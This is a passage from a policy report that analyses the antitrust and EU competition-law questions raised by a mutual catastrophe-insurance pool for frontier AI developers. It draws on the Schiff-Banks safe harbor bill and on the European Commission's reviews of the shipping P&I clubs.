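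Trout could answer that the mandate applies only to frontier companies and that premiums would vary with the size of a developer's business, both of which would help a start-up. But the members would decide how steeply premiums rose with size, and the largest members would gain if small rivals paid more. The critics are right that this is a weakness, and an exemption that covered admission and pricing without outside review would make it worse.

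### Guidance and review letters

The easiest remedy is a public statement from the Justice Department and the FTC about what they will allow. In 2014 the agencies said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. They have issued no comparable statement on AI, and in late 2024 they withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They have since asked for comments on a replacement.

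Guidance would reassure company lawyers, but it cannot stop customers or state governments from suing. Subscribers filed the September lawsuit, and no guidance from Ferguson could have prevented it.

A business review letter is more specific. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which replies whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Just Security says this often takes months, too long for researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw. The delay matters much less for a mutual, which would take a year or more to set up and could submit its complete rules. The government can also move quickly, as in 2020, when the agencies promised to answer companies cooperating against COVID-19 within seven days. Like guidance, though, a letter does not bind private plaintiffs or courts.

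The mutual's research could be better protected. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture are judged only under the rule of reason, and if they lose, they pay actual rather than triple damages. *Just Security* argues that this law would help little because urgent collaboration seldom has a formal contract. A mutual would have a formal contract, so its pooled work on controlling AI agents might well qualify.

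### The Schiff-Banks bill

Congress could go further and exempt certain acts by statute. On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to do so, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) calls it a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor". The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance about listed dangers, including foreign theft of models, help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control. Companies could also agree to delay or limit AI systems to reduce those dangers if they first notified the Justice Department in writing, but they would not have to wait for its approval.

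The bill was not written for an insurer, and it suits some parts of a mutual better than others. Together, the bill and the existing insurance exemption would leave one important gap.

| What the pool does | Existing insurance exemption | Schiff-Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sets premiums jointly | Probably applies | Does not apply |
| Shares safety information | Doubtful if rivals' engineers see it | Applies to the listed dangers, but not to prices or costs |
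| Sets conditions of cover | Probably applies to the terms of a policy | Applies if they limit a model's release, use or development |
| Refuses a rival membership | Probably applies unless it is a boycott | Does not apply |
| Makes cover depend on a delay | Plausible for one untested model, unlikely for a common timetable | Applies after notice |

The exemption does not cover a mutual's refusal to admit a rival that needs its insurance to stay in business. This gap may be justified, since exempting such refusals would do the most harm.

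Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed danger, though an insubstantial part of the action could serve another purpose. A mutual might fail this test because it also aims to reduce its claims. A plaintiff could argue that saving members money was a substantial purpose of every condition the mutual set. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that says an insurer's interest in preventing losses does not count against it.

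The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists price-fixing and boycotts among the things that stay illegal. In the U.S. Senate text, however, that restriction applies only to the clause on sharing information, not to the separate clause on delays. Developers might argue that the delay clause allows them to punish a rival that breaks a joint delay, perhaps by cutting off its insurance cover. The notices would also be exempt from public disclosure, so customers might never learn that a delay was coordinated.

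As safeguards, the Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the listed dangers overall, and private parties could still sue over anything outside the exemption. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, says in a statement from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) that companies would lose their excuse for staying silent about threats. That is a fair point, because an exemption would show how much of the developers' reluctance to cooperate comes from antitrust law and how much from rivalry.

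The bill's prospects are uncertain. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) records its introduction but no later vote on it as a separate bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, and Claims Journal also cited a source who said the proposal was part of that bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions of the defence bill by mid-October. The exemption does not appear to have become law by early December.

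An antitrust exemption may not last even if Congress passes it. The bill copies the approach of a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, which Congress has to renew. Political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal, according to ArcaMax. If an exemption expired, researchers could stop sharing warnings, but a mutual could not stop so easily because its members would have promised to pay for one another's disasters over many years.

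### An independent manager

Developers could reduce their legal risk without waiting for Congress by having an independent manager run the pool. The manager's staff would inspect each developer, keep the findings from the other members and set every premium by a published formula. Each member would see its own results and receive general warnings, for example that a certain attack had defeated several models. The pool's board could choose the manager and approve the budget, but would have no vote on whether a particular model qualified for cover.

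This would make another *Hydrolevel* much less likely, because developers would not judge their competitors' products. It would also address some of their worries about trade secrets. But it would not give them antitrust immunity. If the five developers told the manager to impose a common delay, a court would treat the instruction as an agreement among them.

An independent manager would also limit how closely members could watch one another. Friedman and Trout both want rivals to do this, partly because rivals understand the technology best. The more strictly a mutual separates its members, the more it resembles an outside insurer owned by its customers. A compromise would let engineers on loan from members advise on testing methods, while permanent staff tested each model and made the decisions.

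An independent manager and a business review letter are probably enough for a voluntary mutual that does not try to coordinate releases. Trout's compulsory mutual needs a statute anyway, and that statute could exempt specified acts from antitrust law and appoint an agency to hear appeals and approve any joint delay. Supervision would matter even more if a state passed the law instead of Congress. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a North Carolina licensing board run by dentists could not claim the state's immunity from antitrust law, because no state official actively supervised its campaign against cheaper teeth-whitening businesses. A mutual run by developers under a California law would face the same objection. Developers that sell in Europe would still have to comply with European competition law, whatever American lawmakers decided.

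## How European competition law treated the P&I clubs

European competition law applies to agreements that restrict competition in Europe, even if the companies are based elsewhere. The European Commission, which enforces it, reviewed the shipowners' P&I clubs three times between 1981 and 2012. It let them keep sharing claims but pressed them to change several rules. These reviews are the nearest European precedent for a developers' pool, because the Commission had to decide when competitors may insure a risk together on the ground that none could insure it alone.

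### Article 101 and its exemption

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition in the EU and may affect trade between its member states. Nonprofit mutuals count as companies because they supply insurance. Article 101(3) lifts the ban if an agreement meets four conditions:

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress
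- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit
- every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit
- it does not let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

*International Group Pooling Agreement and International Group Agreement of P&I Clubs* (Ji, 2012) explains that an agreement has to meet all four conditions. Even a very large benefit therefore cannot justify an unnecessary restriction.

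Article 102 separately forbids companies from abusing a dominant position, which several companies can hold together. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide yearly revenue for breaking either article. The maximum fine for Alphabet would be about $51 billion at its recent rate of revenue.

### The 1985 exemption

The clubs sent the Commission their International Group Agreement in 1981. Its main restriction was that when a shipowner wanted to change clubs, the new club could not quote a lower rate than the present club unless a committee of experts found the present club's rate unreasonably high. The International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 1985* (1985) justifies this restriction on the grounds that if one member of a mutual pays too little, the others have to pay more.

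The Commission objected in 1983 and again in 1984, and Greek shipowners also made a complaint. The clubs then offered several concessions. An owner could now move at a lower rate by signing with the new club before September 30, almost five months before the new cover began. A departing owner could give a bank guarantee for future calls instead of paying a lump sum called a release call. The clubs also replaced their minimum rate for oil tankers with a yearly recommendation.

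In December 1985 the Commission exempted the amended agreement for ten years. It saw a "strong likelihood" that the pool would break up without the agreement, according to the International Group of P&I Clubs' *Review by the European Commission*.

The September procedure was almost useless. The *Commission Decision of 12 April 1999* (European Commission, 1999) lists 145 requests between 1986 and 1994, with no data for 1989, and only one led to a change of club. In September, a club quoting for a ship could not yet know what reinsurance would cost the next year. It also risked losing the other clubs' reinsurance for that ship for two years if the experts decided that its quote was too low.

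### When the Commission thought pooling was necessary

The clubs asked for a renewal in 1995. Greek shipowners complained again, this time about the pool itself, and in 1997 the Commission sent the clubs new objections. The clubs amended both their agreements before the Commission decided the case in April 1999.

The European Commission first considered whether the pool restricted competition. It reasoned that companies do not compete to supply insurance that none of them could supply alone, so by combining they add a supplier to the market without removing one. In that case, Article 101(1) does not apply to the pool or to any rule the pool needs in order to work. Ji criticises the 1985 decision for skipping this step and going straight to the exemption. The order matters because companies that rely on an exemption must prove they meet its conditions.

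To find out how large a pool had to be, the Commission asked leading London brokers and the clubs' main reinsurers how much reinsurance an insurer could buy with a given share of the world's shipping. They said that 30% of tonnage would be enough for $1.5 billion and 45% for $2 billion, but that anything above $3 billion would need more than half. The largest club insured about 16% of tonnage, and the clubs together insured 89%. A combined share that large would normally count heavily against them, but the Commission accepted their pool because no second pool could have been large enough to offer the same cover.

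Some of this evidence came from reinsurers that did business with the clubs and may have wanted to keep that business. The Commission also had little to check the evidence against, since insurers outside the Group normally sold no more than about $500 million of cover. The Commission made the clubs report every year on whether they still needed the pool, and said it would withdraw their exemption if their market share exceeded twice the share a pool needed. For example, if a pool had come to need only 40% of tonnage, the limit would have been 80% and the clubs would have exceeded it.

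The same evidence justified the clubs buying reinsurance together. Pool members can usually reinsure their own shares separately, but most clubs could not have obtained nearly as much reinsurance that way.

### What the clubs changed in 1999

The cap on overspill calls is low today partly because of the European Commission. The clubs had agreed that all of them would offer cover of up to about $18 billion. To fund it, they could make overspill calls of up to 20% of a ship's liability limit. The Commission objected that many owners wanted less cover and that the clubs, which dominated the market, gave them no choice. Critics also argued that a call that large would bankrupt much of the industry. The clubs cut the maximum call to 2.5%, which reduced the common cover to about $4.25 billion, and made clear that any club could sell more or less cover outside the pool.

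The Commission accepted the lower figure because a pool of mutuals needs one agreed level of cover. No club would share another's $4 billion claim if its own members could claim only $1 billion. The Commission also expected even the largest call to be less than 10% of annual operating costs for most ships.

The rule against undercutting was harder to justify. The Commission agreed that clubs need some discipline over the price of claims they share, since otherwise owners would all move to whichever club charged less for cover that every club helped pay for. But at the time each club paid the first $5 million of a claim alone, and that layer accounted for 82% of claims by value. A club that charged less for this layer would cost the others nothing, so applying the rule to it restricted competition and needed an exemption.

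The Commission granted an exemption for another ten years, mainly because it thought nobody could police a rule limited to shared claims. A club could cut its whole rate and pretend that the saving came from small claims, which clubs did not share. The clubs agreed to leave administrative costs out of the rule and to publish them as a percentage of income. The Commission concluded that enough competition remained, because clubs could still compete on those costs and on service. This was a generous reading of the fourth condition, since the cost of claims is a large part of what an owner pays for. The rule applied only in the first year after an owner changed clubs, but the Commission pointed out that this is when a lower price would attract an owner.

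Insurers outside the Group could get reinsurance for the largest claims only from the clubs. The Commission objected under Article 102 that the clubs had no objective conditions for accepting commercial insurers and no appeal for those they refused. Under the amended rules, an applicant had to be financially sound, offer similar cover and pay a fair share of pooled claims. A committee would normally make a recommendation within 30 days, and the clubs would then vote. A rejected insurer would get written reasons within ten days and could appeal to three arbitrators, whose decision was binding.

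Access remained narrow despite these safeguards. The Standard Club (2011), itself one of the clubs, said that the clubs reinsured other insurers mainly to reach shipowners whose national laws prevented them from joining a club directly.

### The investigation of 2010 to 2012

The clubs could not renew their exemption when it expired in February 2009, because since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions for exemption. The Commission can investigate if it doubts a company's judgment. In August 2010 it opened a case on the clubs, saying it feared that their rules might harm shipowners and outside insurers (European Commission, 2010).

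Officials again questioned the rule against undercutting. They suggested that the old club could give the new one data about the ship and ask it to set a fair rate. According to the Standard Club's summary, the clubs replied that this would not work because rates are confidential, so members might never notice that they were subsidising an owner who paid too little. They also argued that a club about to lose an owner would have to cut its own rate, and that repeated cuts could destroy the pool.

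The clubs also argued that competition on rates cannot reduce their total costs and only moves them from one owner to another. That is true of past claims. But a club under pressure to charge less would have more reason to insist on safer ships, which could reduce future claims.

The other two issues were release calls and reinsurance. Officials suspected that some clubs' release calls did not match the claims still to come, and that owners who left the Group had no right to give a bank guarantee instead of paying. The clubs answered that owners could appeal to an expert committee and that every club accepted guarantees in practice. Officials also thought the clubs' joint reinsurance might leave too little reinsurance for insurers outside the Group. The clubs said those insurers had chosen to sell smaller policies.

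The Commission closed the case on August 1, 2012, without finding that the rules were legal. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2012) says that its inquiries among shipowners, brokers and insurers were "not sufficiently conclusive to confirm the Commission's initial concerns". Many of the clubs' customers were satisfied. Maritime Professional's *ICS Welcomes EC Halt to P&I Investigations* (2012) reports that the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents over 80% of the world's merchant fleet, welcomed the closure. The clubs still limit undercutting, and the International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 2023* (2023) describes its restraints as "the minimum necessary".

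### Would developers need a single pool?

At first glance, the Commission's reasoning supports a developers' mutual. No frontier developer sells catastrophe insurance, so forming a mutual would not end any competition among its members to supply it. A mutual could also supply the $2 billion of cover in Trout's mandate, which ordinary insurers probably would not.

It is less clear that all the developers would have to join the same mutual. The clubs needed most of the world's ships to support very large cover. Extra developers would bring more money but would barely spread the risk, because their systems share flaws. The figures below assume, as in the earlier examples, that each member can pay $4 billion and that any two members' losses have a correlation of 0.5.

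| Members | Money the pool could raise | Number of independent members that would spread risk equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $8 billion | 1.3 |
| 3 | $12 billion | 1.5 |
| 5 | $20 billion | 1.7 |

If a flaw caused a disaster at both members of the smallest pool, the pool would owe $4 billion under Trout's minimum limit and could raise twice that. Five developers could therefore form two competing mutuals, and the Commission might ask why they had not. If the five were equal in size and two were enough for a pool, the 1999 test would limit each pool to 80% of the market, or four developers. A pool that had to raise $20 billion for one disaster would need all five, so the legal argument for a single pool is stronger if the pool offers more cover.

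Two mutuals would create a problem for safety, because a developer that disliked one mutual's inspections could move to the other. The clubs' history suggests a partial solution, in which each mutual would pay the first $500 million of any claim on it and the two would share anything larger. They could then defend common inspection standards as necessary for sharing claims, and still compete on service and administrative costs. Ordinary insurers might also be able to cover the first $500 million.

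A joint underwriting association could also provide the cover, without giving developers any control over one another. If a government had already set one up, the developers would struggle to show that they needed a mutual. They would also have to reassess regularly whether they needed one, because insurers may be willing to sell much more cover in a few years.

### Terms for newcomers

The clubs' procedure for outside insurers would be a good starting point for admitting new developers, but a start-up would need more protection. A marine insurer that the clubs rejected could still sell smaller policies, whereas a start-up rejected by a compulsory mutual might have to close. The mutual should therefore cover a rejected start-up until the arbitrators decide, at least for models it has already released. At least one arbitrator should also understand AI, since the dispute might depend on whether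 a safety test was reasonable.

A voting rule that works for many clubs could be dangerous in a small pool. At the time of the 1999 decision, three-quarters of the clubs could withhold the pool's benefits from any club whose policy terms they had not approved. In a mutual of five developers, four could use the same rule to shut out the fifth.

A dispute like the one over the $18 billion limit could arise if the largest AI developers made every member buy $20 billion of cover. A small developer could complain that it needed much less and could not afford the calls. A legal minimum of $2 billion would be easier to defend, because Article 101 generally does not apply to conduct that the law requires.

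### Competition between the members themselves

P&I clubs are insurers that compete to cover shipowners. The Commission asked whether their agreements made insurance worse or more expensive. It did not have to ask whether the agreements raised the price of shipping goods, because they did not set freight rates or decide when an owner could launch a new ship. The members of an AI mutual would compete with one another to sell AI models, so the mutual's conditions could affect what customers pay for models and when they get them. Even if developers showed that they need one another to insure against a disaster, they would not have shown that they need to coordinate their releases.

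European competition law would probably allow developers in a pool to adopt common safety tests. The European Commission let the clubs approve one another's policy terms because no club should have to pay for cover on terms it had not agreed to. Developers could similarly refuse to share losses from a model that had not passed certain tests, if they applied the same tests to everyone.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists possible forms of cooperation, including an agreement to pause development if a model crosses a safety threshold. If every developer had to pause, including those whose models had not crossed the threshold, the mutual could not defend the pause as necessary for sharing claims and would have to rely on the four conditions.

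The developers would have one helpful precedent on the benefits of a pause, because in 1999 the Commission counted compensation for pollution victims as a benefit of the clubs' pool, although those victims were not its customers. But the developers would have to prove that a pause prevents harm, which is harder than proving that an insurance policy exists. They would also have to show that a milder measure would not work. The fourth condition might be the hardest to meet, because little competition to develop better models would remain while all five developers paused.

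Pooled safety research would be easier to defend. Felstead quotes a 2023 EU regulation stating that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills. The regulation automatically exempts competitors only if their combined market share is 25% or less, so the largest developers would probably have to show that their research met the four conditions.

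An independent manager could keep developers' secrets as the clubs' managers do, by not telling one member what another pays. Secrecy would be harder to keep with only five members. If premiums depended partly on planned releases, a developer that knew its own premium and the mutual's total income might guess that a rival was about to launch a large model. The manager could reduce this risk by publishing totals only once a year, after the releases.
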